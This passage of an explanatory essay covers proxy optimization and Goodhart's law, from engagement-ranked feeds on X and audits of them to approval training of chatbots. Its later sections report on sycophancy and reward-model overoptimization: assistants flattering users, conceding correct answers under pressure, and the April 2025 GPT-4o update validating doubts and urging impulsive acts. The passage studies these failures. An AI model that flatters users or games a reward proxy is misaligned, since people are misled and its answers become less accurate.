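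The four attributes compete for users' limited attention and for space on the screen. In the illustration, overall utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the feed starts with 7 each for diversity and well-being and 1 each for revenue and engagement quality, for a total of 16. Moving resources towards the measured pair, revenue and engagement quality, at first raises the total, which peaks at 20 when all four stand at 5. The proxy can still improve beyond that point. If the machine carries on until the measured attributes reach about 7.1 each and the others reach 0, the total falls to about 14.1, lower than where it began, even though the designers' figures have risen throughout.

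The theorem generalizes this pattern. It says that optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually push overall utility below any level one cares to name. It relies on these assumptions:

- Utility is continuous and rises with every attribute, and so does the proxy with every attribute it includes.
- Resources are limited, and every attribute uses some of them.
- For any given level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.
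- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere.
- The machine keeps going until the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

The boundedness condition is plausible where returns diminish, so that a tenth hour of entertainment adds less than the first while the sleep it displaces becomes more valuable. Conversely, where that condition fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete proxy that a machine can optimize to the limit without permanently lowering utility. The condition about omitted attributes matters just as much to the size of the loss, which can be unlimited only if something can keep getting worse. In the feed example, no attribute drops below 0, so the loss stops at a total of 14.1.

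The last assumption is doubtful for real companies, because few pursue a single fixed measure to its limit. The word "eventually" also doesn't specify when. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reviews several proposals for limiting optimization power, and stopping early would have been enough in the feed example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two other remedies, which are to hold the omitted attributes constant while the machine improves the rest, or to keep revising the proxy. With revision, each small step is an improvement if the person always includes the attributes that matter most at the current margin and the machine moves slowly and wastes nothing. But the person must notice that diversity has become scarce before the feed eliminates it, which is difficult because diversity was left out of the proxy for being hard to measure.

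### An impulsive self and a reflective self

The problem may be treating what people do as evidence of what they want, even when no attribute is missing and no publisher is cheating. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away.

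The model assumes a platform that wants to maximize users' welfare but can observe only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If the item on the screen appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to leave. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, foreseeing what the impulsive self will do.

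Three features of the content matter. One is its average value to the reflective self, *v*, compared with *W*, the value of spending the same time elsewhere. Another is its span, *q*, the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more. The last is its "moreishness", *m*, the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. (Kleinberg and colleagues write *p* for this, but that letter stands for pull above.) A session falls into two phases. The user first sees 1/(1 − *q*) items on average while the reflective self is still interested, and gains *v* − *W* from each. Then the impulsive self keeps the user there for another *m*/(1 − *m*) items on average, each of which costs *W* and brings nothing. So for a user who opens the app:

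- expected engagement = 1/(1 − *q*) + *m*/(1 − *m*)
- expected welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *mW*/(1 − *m*)

In the two formulas, moreishness lengthens the session and lowers the user's welfare. For content with *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, a user sees 5 items on average and gains 10 units of welfare if the content is not moreish at all. Raising *m* to 0.8 lengthens the average session to 9 items and cuts welfare to 6. At *m* = 0.9, the session averages 14 items and welfare falls to 1. Welfare reaches zero at about *m* = 0.91. Beyond that point, the reflective self expects a loss and stops opening the app, so engagement drops from its maximum to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues liken this to going "cold turkey". They prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximizes engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

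Engagement can also rise for a good reason. If the platform leaves *m* at 0 and raises the span to about 0.89, the average session again lasts 9 items, but welfare is 18, three times that of the other nine-item session. The platform cannot tell from session length alone which kind of session it has produced. An ordinary experiment that compares two versions of a feed by time spent would score them equally.

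Moreish content can also be enjoyable, and Kleinberg and colleagues consider a case in which value rises with moreishness. If the gain in value is large enough, engagement and welfare increase together up to a point and then diverge, so engagement is a reliable proxy for welfare only up to that point. They also show that when the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value. For example, a long series of instructional videos has a longer span and a lower value if one short video would have taught the user the same thing, even if the user feels no compulsion to keep watching.

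In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. They call such content salad, as opposed to junk food. Platforms could find out which they are serving by asking people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish. Surveys produce much less data than behaviour does, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them more to check the proxy than to replace it.

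Two of the model's assumptions are questionable. First, the reflective self correctly predicts its own lapses and stays away when the app isn't worth it, so on average no user ends up worse off than if the app did not exist. People who underestimate how long they'll scroll lack this protection, so the app could harm them more than the model allows. Second, Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. This is reasonable for somebody who regrets last night's scrolling, but less clearly so for somebody whose reflective self disapproves of every idle pleasure, and the formulas don't determine which self should count.

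### What the diagnosis takes for granted

Each of these models has a separate symbol or formula for the target. Manheim and Garrabrant treat it as the true goal of a "regulator", Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell as a person's utility, and Kleinberg and colleagues as the welfare of the reflective self. The target need not be measurable, but it must be possible to define it without mentioning the proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise starts from a true, unobserved objective and defines the problem as the gap between it and the reward used in training. It describes that objective as what the developers want, which may differ from what users want.

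In most of these models, the target also stays fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let people change the proxy as often as they like, but the underlying utility function stays the same. Kleinberg and colleagues let the user grow tired of a session, but the content served today doesn't affect what either of the user's two selves will want next month. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops the assumption that errors are independent of the target, but still treats the target as a separate quantity that optimization selects for without changing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang come closer to a changing target by simulating a user whose declared preferences drift towards whatever the recommender has already shown. The version that looked best to designers who underestimated this drift scored 986 on the true goal, when 56,539 was possible.

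Goodhart's law applies only when a measure stands in for a separate goal. Suppose a company defines a good video as one that people choose to keep watching. Viewing time is then the goal itself, so optimizing it cannot make the measure diverge from the goal. This definition relies on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. A critic who says the company's feed has gone wrong must first argue for a different account of what is good for viewers, and Goodhart's law does not supply one.

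## Feeds ranked by predicted engagement

X, called Twitter until July 2023, ranks its main feed by predicting what each user will do with each post. It is the only major social network that has published parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Researchers have also audited the feed and altered it in experiments, so there is both a real formula to examine and some evidence of its effects.

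### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

X first released ranking code in 2023 and replaced it with a new system in 2026. In August 2026 it added the settings that determine how much each signal counts, as Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reports. The author of *A Like Is Worth 0.5* read the August code with the help of AI and describes roughly this sequence each time a user loads the feed:

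1. The software gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. Others come from strangers, and a model called Phoenix finds them by comparing posts with the user's profile and recent activity.
2. Phoenix makes about sixty predictions for each post, such as the probability that this user will like it, reply to it or report it, and how many seconds she will spend looking at it.
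3. The software multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
4. It adjusts the totals, for example by lowering the scores of posts from strangers and of repeated posts by one author, and keeps the 50 best posts.
5. Further checks remove posts that X restricts, and the user receives 35.
6. X logs what the user does. Her new activity feeds into the next round of predictions, and the accumulated logs serve as training data when engineers update the model.

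According to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, an earlier version of Phoenix looked at the last 128 posts a user had engaged with. An evening of arguing about football could therefore change the next morning's feed.

Like box-office receipts in the 1940s, the logs record responses only to what was on offer. X compensates a little with software that can move one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. This affects only one place in 35, but Adorno and Horkheimer thought a studio would do less for an untried script.

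### The score of two posts

The score in the third step is a weighted sum. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the predictions for one user and one post, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the weights, then:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

The 2023 release used the same kind of formula with about ten predictions. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 12 for a visit to the author's profile that leads to further activity, and 13.5 for a reply. helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm* gives a weight of about −369 for reporting a tweet. The weights soon changed. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* had reported a reply as worth 27 retweets, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that Twitter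 had already updated the file once since releasing it.

In August 2026 a like still had a weight of 0.5, but a reply had a weight of only 5. Copying a post's link, presumably to send it to somebody, had a weight of 20. The table applies five of the August weights to invented probabilities for two posts, a photograph of a heron and a taunt about the political party the user votes for. The user follows both authors.

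| Predicted action | Weight | Heron: probability | Heron: points | Taunt: probability | Taunt: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.0500 | 3% | 0.0150 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 0.0250 | 4% | 0.2000 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.3% | 0.0600 | 0.3% | 0.0600 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.0432 | 0.3% | −0.1296 |
| Report | −234 | 0% | 0 | 0.02% | −0.0468 |
| **Score** | | | **0.0918** | | **0.0986** |

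The taunt ranks slightly higher because of replies, although the user is more than three times as likely to like the heron and three times as likely to dismiss the taunt. Based on likes, replies and reports alone, the 2023 weights would have produced a much wider gap, with the taunt at 0.481 and the heron at 0.118.

Small changes to the formula reverse the order. The software multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75, so if the user did not follow the author of the taunt, its score would drop to 0.074 and the heron would rank higher. X has also kept revising the weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an unofficial summary of the later releases, the X user Mick reports that the weight for "not interested" moved in several steps from −43.2 in August to −55.72 after November, and puts the weight for a like at 0.708. If the other weights stayed the same, the same two posts shown to the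 same user would now score 0.100 for the heron and 0.067 for the taunt.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that these weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action, not counts of what other people have done. People often misread the weights as points that each click adds or subtracts, as in the claim, which circulated after the August release, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Rare actions need large weights to affect the total, so part of the difference between the weights for a like and a reply reflects how common they are, and only part can reflect how much X values them.

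None of the five predictions measures whether the user was glad to have seen the post. "Not interested" comes closest, but it depends on people bothering to use the button. X has also kept some of its software private, including the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. The published code shows how the feed is put together, but finding out what users think of it requires asking them.

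### The Milli audit

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) surveyed Twitter users. The audit was designed to separate two explanations for an angry feed. Users may follow angry people, in which case the software only passes on their choices, or the software may pick out the angry tweets from those available.

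Over about two weeks in February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension hid each person's Twitter page while it collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they reported the emotions the author expressed, the emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated the leaning, any hostility towards the other side, and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

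The next table shows the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, which measure how spread out the ratings of the chronological tweets were.

| What participants reported | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
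| Anger felt by the reader, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings towards their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a normal curve, an effect of 0.47 would mean that a tweet from the ranked feed was angrier than one from the chronological feed about 63 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The effect of −0.18 would mean that readers preferred the ranked feed's political tweet about 45 times in 100. The first difference is moderate and the second is small, but people see many tweets.

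Milli and colleagues had predicted most of this before collecting any data. They had also expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, because companies test their feeds on whether people come back, but readers felt more of all four emotions in the survey: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. In case partisan readers saw hostility that was not there, the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 judge the tweets' tone and leaning, and its labels gave similar results.

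Both feeds drew on Twitter's actual users, and the chronological feed contained only accounts that the participant had chosen to follow. The ranking therefore added anger beyond what came from those choices. The last row of the table shows that, on politics, the ranking chose tweets that people were less likely to say they wanted. This is evidence that the extra anger was not what people wanted, even though someone who follows a politician may like the politician's angriest tweets best.

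### Ranking by what people say they want

One possible fix is to rank tweets by whether people say they want to see more like them. Milli and colleagues tested this on the tweets they had already collected, roughly twenty per participant. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then built a new feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed contained more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the one ranked by Twitter.

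The new feed was calmer, as people had in effect asked. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, and almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between the new feed and Twitter's.

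The small pool may explain some of this. Twitter's ranking had selected about half of the tweets in it, so it may have contained few civil posts from opponents. Milli and colleagues also tested a version that broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favoring the less hostile one. It greatly reduced attacks on the other side without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. That version requires somebody to decide that such attacks are bad even when readers do not object to them.

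The audit covers one moment in one company's feed, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users overall. Rating twenty tweets in a survey is different from scrolling past them. But other studies have found a similar gap. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults clearly distinguished between posts that attract engagement and posts that an ideal feed should prioritize. The experiments in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), with 141 and 250 participants, let people set how much weight their feeds gave to different values, and the resulting feeds differed substantially from the engagement-ranked ones. Neither study shows that people would be happier after a year with a feed they had designed.

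### What a reply indicates

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave 715 X users a standard questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared each person's answers with the values expressed in the posts on their feeds, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). X's ranking was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers offer an explanation for this mismatch in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (2026).

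Replies appear to be the cause. They made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions, according to Slashdot's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but the researchers explain in Fast Company Middle East that X's system learned more from them than from the many likes. People tend to like what they agree with, but they often reply in order to object. The effect was stronger for Democrats, apparently because they objected more to the posts they replied to.

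This matches the example of the heron and the taunt, where a 4 per cent chance of a reply outweighed everything the user liked. It also suggests that a company could address the problem without a survey, by trying to distinguish friendly replies from angry ones or by giving replies less weight. X cut its published weight for a reply from 13.5 to 5 between 2023 and August 2026. The August code also adds 15 to that weight for original posts by people who follow each other, perhaps because replies among friends are less likely to be quarrels.

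### Experiments that change the feed

An audit can compare what two feeds contain, but measuring how a feed affects people who use it for a week or more requires an experiment. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment on X in the summer of 2024, during the US election campaign. The researchers did not need X's cooperation because participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their feed as it loaded. The extension used a language model to find hostile political posts, defined as those expressing at least four of eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, social distrust and support for undemocratic practices.

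Of the 1,256 people who completed the study, 727 were in an experiment that pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and 529 were in one that added more of them. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds stayed as they were. After three days of normal use and seven days of rearranged feeds, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Piccardi and colleagues point out that Americans' attitudes took about three years to cool by a similar amount. In short surveys inside the feed, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 with fewer hostile posts and rose by about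 5 with more. Participants' emotions over the whole week did not change detectably.

The experiment also found no significant change in engagement, whether measured by time on X, visits, likes or reposts. Hostile political posts did not attract more engagement than moderate ones, which weakens the claim that a platform must show hostile posts to keep people's attention. Piccardi and colleagues think that any effect on engagement would be small, but the results don't rule out one large enough to matter to a company. The repost rate was 0.46 per cent in the group that saw fewer hostile posts and 0.74 per cent in the control group, a difference that could have arisen by chance.

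In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking instead of a modified version. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to either the ranked feed or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some participants therefore had to switch the ranking on, others had to switch it off, and the rest kept the feed they already used.

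Switching the ranking on increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations compared with staying on the chronological feed. It also shifted a combined measure of opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Users switched to the ranked feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view President Zelensky of Ukraine positively. Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. Neither change affected party loyalty, hostility between the parties or users' well-being.

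Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed contained more posts by political activists and 58 per cent fewer by news organizations. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists, and the share of conservative posts in their chronological feeds was then 9 percentage points higher than in those of people who had never switched. Someone who later turns the ranking off will therefore keep seeing posts from many of the accounts it led them to follow.

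That account is plausible but unproven. Only 24 per cent of participants had been using the chronological feed, which users had to choose, and people who choose it may respond differently to the same posts. Differences in age, education and other recorded characteristics did not explain the asymmetry, but differences in temperament might. The study also cannot establish that predicted engagement caused the conservative tilt, since a platform's owner can influence a ranking in other ways.

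### When engagement is a fair guide

In the largest earlier experiment on the subject, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. The change altered the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues think this is to be expected when a ranking is switched off after it has already shaped whom people follow. If they are right, the result is weak evidence about the effect of introducing the ranking. Their explanation also makes a harmful effect harder to rule out, so it needs testing on platforms other than X before anyone relies on it.

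There is also direct evidence that people like ranked feeds. In a post for TensorFlow (2019), a machine-learning toolkit, Twitter reported that both its surveys and its usage data showed that users were more satisfied when the best tweets came first. Twitter had an interest in that result and gave no figures, but the Milli audit also found that, across all tweets, participants wanted the ranked ones slightly more than the chronological ones. Most tweets are not about politics, and a like on a joke, a football goal or a photo of a bird may be a good sign that someone enjoyed it. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, entertainment accounts supplied 52 per cent of posts in the ranked feed and 42 per cent in the chronological one.

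A chronological feed is also a low standard to beat. It favours whoever posted last, including accounts the user may have lost interest in years ago. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a more useful comparison, in which researchers tested an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological feed, and a third that demoted constant posters and posts likely to be toxic and promoted constructive ones. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. A company can therefore rank posts without maximizing engagement.

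### Which findings are proxy failures

The political tweets in the Milli audit are the clearest Goodhart effect among these findings, if the feed is meant to show people what they say they want. Twitter's own tests had found that its ranking increased the time people spent on the platform, yet people in the audit wanted its political selections less than the chronological ones. Twitter's tests measured the whole feed, so they do not prove that the unwanted tweets kept people there. Epstein and colleagues explain the connection by showing how an angry reply can count as interest. Better measurement could fix much of this problem.

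The rise in anger is a proxy failure only where people also say they would rather not have seen the post, because people sometimes want to read things that make them angry. The conservative shift on X does not fit the diagnosis, because leaving political opinions unchanged was never the feed's goal, and a user who has come to like the activists she now follows may be entirely satisfied. Hostility towards the other party mostly harms other people, so a feed could increase it while serving each of its users perfectly.

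Ranking by stated preference gave participants what they had asked for, including attacks on their opponents, so anyone who objects to that feed is objecting to ranking by what people say they want.

The new accounts people followed on X make it harder to treat follows as a measure of deliberate choice. Milli and colleagues used the accounts participants followed as a baseline for their deliberate choices, but acknowledged that the ranking influences those choices over time. If an audit repeated the comparison a few years later and found the two feeds more alike, it could be because the ranking had come to reflect what users want or because users had followed the accounts it showed them.

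## Chatbots trained on approval

While X can adjust its ranking of posts, chatbot developers can change the writing itself. They do this partly through approval training, which adjusts a language model towards responses that people prefer, or that another model predicts they would prefer. This training can produce sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when that makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. Critics usually blame approval training for sycophancy, but recent measurements suggest that it explains less of the problem than they have assumed.

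### From paired answers to a reward model

After its first round of training, a language model continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably answer questions. Developers usually begin by training it further on sample requests with good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Approval training comes next. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, describe the standard version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works roughly like this:

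1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request.
2. A paid rater reads the answers and picks the best one. Some developers also have another AI system choose.
3. Developers use many such choices to build a reward model, a second program that gives any answer a score.
4. The language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. A training algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

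Raters supply choices, while the last step needs scores. Developers usually convert one into the other with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r*ᴬ and *r*ᴮ are the scores of answers A and B, then:

probability that a rater picks A = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ))

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater will prefer either one is 50 per cent. With a lead of 1 point, the chance that the rater will prefer the higher-scoring answer is about 73 per cent, and with a lead of 2 points it is about 88 per cent. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities match the raters' actual choices as closely as possible. Each answer gets a single score, so if some raters like blunt answers and others like gentle ones, the score reflects a compromise between them.

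The reward model is therefore a proxy for raters' choices, which are themselves a proxy for good answers. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on those choices, but the most common way of doing this, direct preference optimization, is mathematically designed to produce the same result.

### How a slight taste becomes a policy

Suppose users ask a chatbot to comment on their opinions. Before approval training, it agrees with them half the time, and its agreeing and disagreeing answers are equally good. Raters slightly prefer agreement and pick the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an agreeing answer then scores ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points, higher than a disagreeing one.

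Training pushes the chatbot towards high scores, not towards matching the raters' 55 per cent. The agreeing answer always scores higher here, so without a constraint the chatbot would end up agreeing every time. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the original model. If the penalty has strength *β*, ideal training multiplies the original odds of agreement by *e*^(0.2/*β*). At *β* = 0.1, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to about 7.4 to 1, so the chatbot agrees 88 per cent of the time. At *β* = 0.05, it agrees 98 per cent of the time.

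Raters also care about accuracy. Suppose the user is mistaken, so the agreeing answer is wrong, and suppose accuracy and agreement add separately to the score. If agreement played no part, raters would choose the accurate answer 60 per cent of the time when the mistake is easy to spot, but only 52 per cent when it is hard to spot. The table shows the results at *β* = 0.1.

| The user's claim | Raters pick the agreeing answer | The trained chatbot agrees |
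|---|---|---|
| An opinion | 55% | 88% |
| A mistake that raters can often spot | 45% | 11% |
| A mistake that raters seldom spot | 53% | 77% |

The same raters and training have made the chatbot firmer about easy mistakes and more likely to give in on hard ones. Whether approval training increases sycophancy overall depends on the mix of questions and on how well raters can judge the answers.

### Optimizing the reward model too hard

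The reward model in this example copies its raters perfectly, which no real one does. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the error that imperfect copying adds in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and optimized answers against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score for the same answers rose at first and then fell. The experiment shows what goes wrong when a reward model copies its raters imperfectly, but it doesn't test whether the raters' judgements are good.

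A year later, Sharma and colleagues examined the judgements themselves, using the reward model from the training of Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2. They had an earlier Claude model write up to 32 answers to each request and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers reduced two kinds of sycophancy: changing an answer to suit the user's belief and repeating a user's mistake. During its reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 came to repeat users' mistakes more often, and more often gave feedback that favoured work the user liked. The effect of harder optimization therefore depended on the method and the kind of sycophancy.

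The same reward model consistently selected less sycophantic answers when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the conversation it was scoring.

### Do raters reward agreement?

Sharma and colleagues first showed that five 2023 assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could lower an assistant's accuracy by up to 27 per cent.

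To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and friendliness, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being picked by more than about 6 percentage points.

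Another test used 266 common misconceptions. Human raters usually preferred an answer that corrected the user and explained why over a persuasive answer that agreed, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. For the hardest group, Claude 2's reward model preferred the sycophantic answer 45 per cent of the time. The human raters did not hold the misconceptions, so the sycophantic answers did not flatter them. They also could not look anything up, so when they chose wrongly, a convincing falsehood had probably fooled them. Using better-informed raters might correct this kind of error but not a preference for flattery.

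Newer evidence suggests that people's preference for agreeable answers is weak and often reasonable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three collections of human choices and separated justified agreement from unjustified. Earlier measures had often counted agreement with a correct claim as sycophancy, though such agreement is accurate. In the Anthropic dataset, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable answer in 24.9 per cent, with the rest tied. The gap was similar in Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots, and almost vanished in Community Alignment, which draws on raters from five countries.

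Raters often liked agreement most where it was appropriate, but not always. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one. A developer's choice of raters can therefore determine whether the reward model learns to reward flattery. Even a weak overall preference can be a concern, because training can amplify it, for example from 55 per cent to 88.

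### Sycophancy before approval training

If raters were the main cause of sycophancy, it should rise sharply during approval training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this on three small models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Its three tests measured whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure, echoes the user's opinions, and protects the user's self-image when giving advice.

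After supervised fine-tuning, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92 per cent of what it would be after approval training. Approval training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On the advice test, the large increase came earlier, when supervised fine-tuning raised the models' scores from between 41 and 53 per cent to between 75 and 84 per cent.

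Approval training accounted for little of the rise in how often OLMo 3 echoed users' opinions. The model did so 72 per cent of the time before any fine-tuning, 80 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 82 per cent after approval training. The largest increase, to 94 per cent, came in the last stage, which rewards answers whose correctness a program can verify and does not optimize for anyone's approval.

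The finding is limited because the models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and their developers trained them on fixed sets of comparisons, without the continuing feedback that a company can collect from its users. Approval training may also have influenced the models indirectly. Developers often take sample answers for supervised fine-tuning from existing chatbots, and if those chatbots flatter, a new model can learn to flatter by imitating them.

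Yang and colleagues point out that the usual explanation attributes sycophancy to users' preferences and leaves out developers' choices about training data. Adorno objected to film producers' appeals to public taste on similar grounds. In this case, however, researchers could test the explanation, and it accounted for only a small part of the sycophancy in these models.

### Approval, return visits and revenue

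A rater's choice, a user's thumbs-up and a return visit measure different things. The rater is paid to judge and usually has no stake in the answer. A thumbs-up comes from a user who may have a stake in it, for example because the chatbot has just praised her business plan, and it is recorded only if she presses the button. A return visit doesn't record a judgement, since the user may come back because the last answer worked or because it didn't and she needs another.

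User ratings and conversation length can conflict. A clear answer to a tax question may earn a thumbs-up and end the conversation, while a vague one may lead to six more messages. Evidence that raters like flattery therefore doesn't show that flattery keeps people talking. A chatbot can also hold a user's attention for hours without giving any answer they would rate highly.

Longer use doesn't necessarily bring in more money either. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee for five questions as for five hundred, and each answer uses computing power that the company pays for. Longer conversations help the company only if they make her more likely to renew. They may, since people tend to cancel services they rarely use, and frequent use of a free version may lead people to pay. But revenue depends less directly on use than it does for a business that sells advertising.

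Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, much as RKO had hired Gallup. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told them the tracking was controversial among colleagues who did not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

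A study OpenAI conducted with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology complicates that defence. It followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, and according to the Times, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, frequent use was poor evidence that the chatbot was helping them.

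### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which some 500 million people used each week. Users soon complained that the chatbot flattered them absurdly. According to the Times, when someone mockingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged that, more seriously, the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

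OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the training more fully. OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data.

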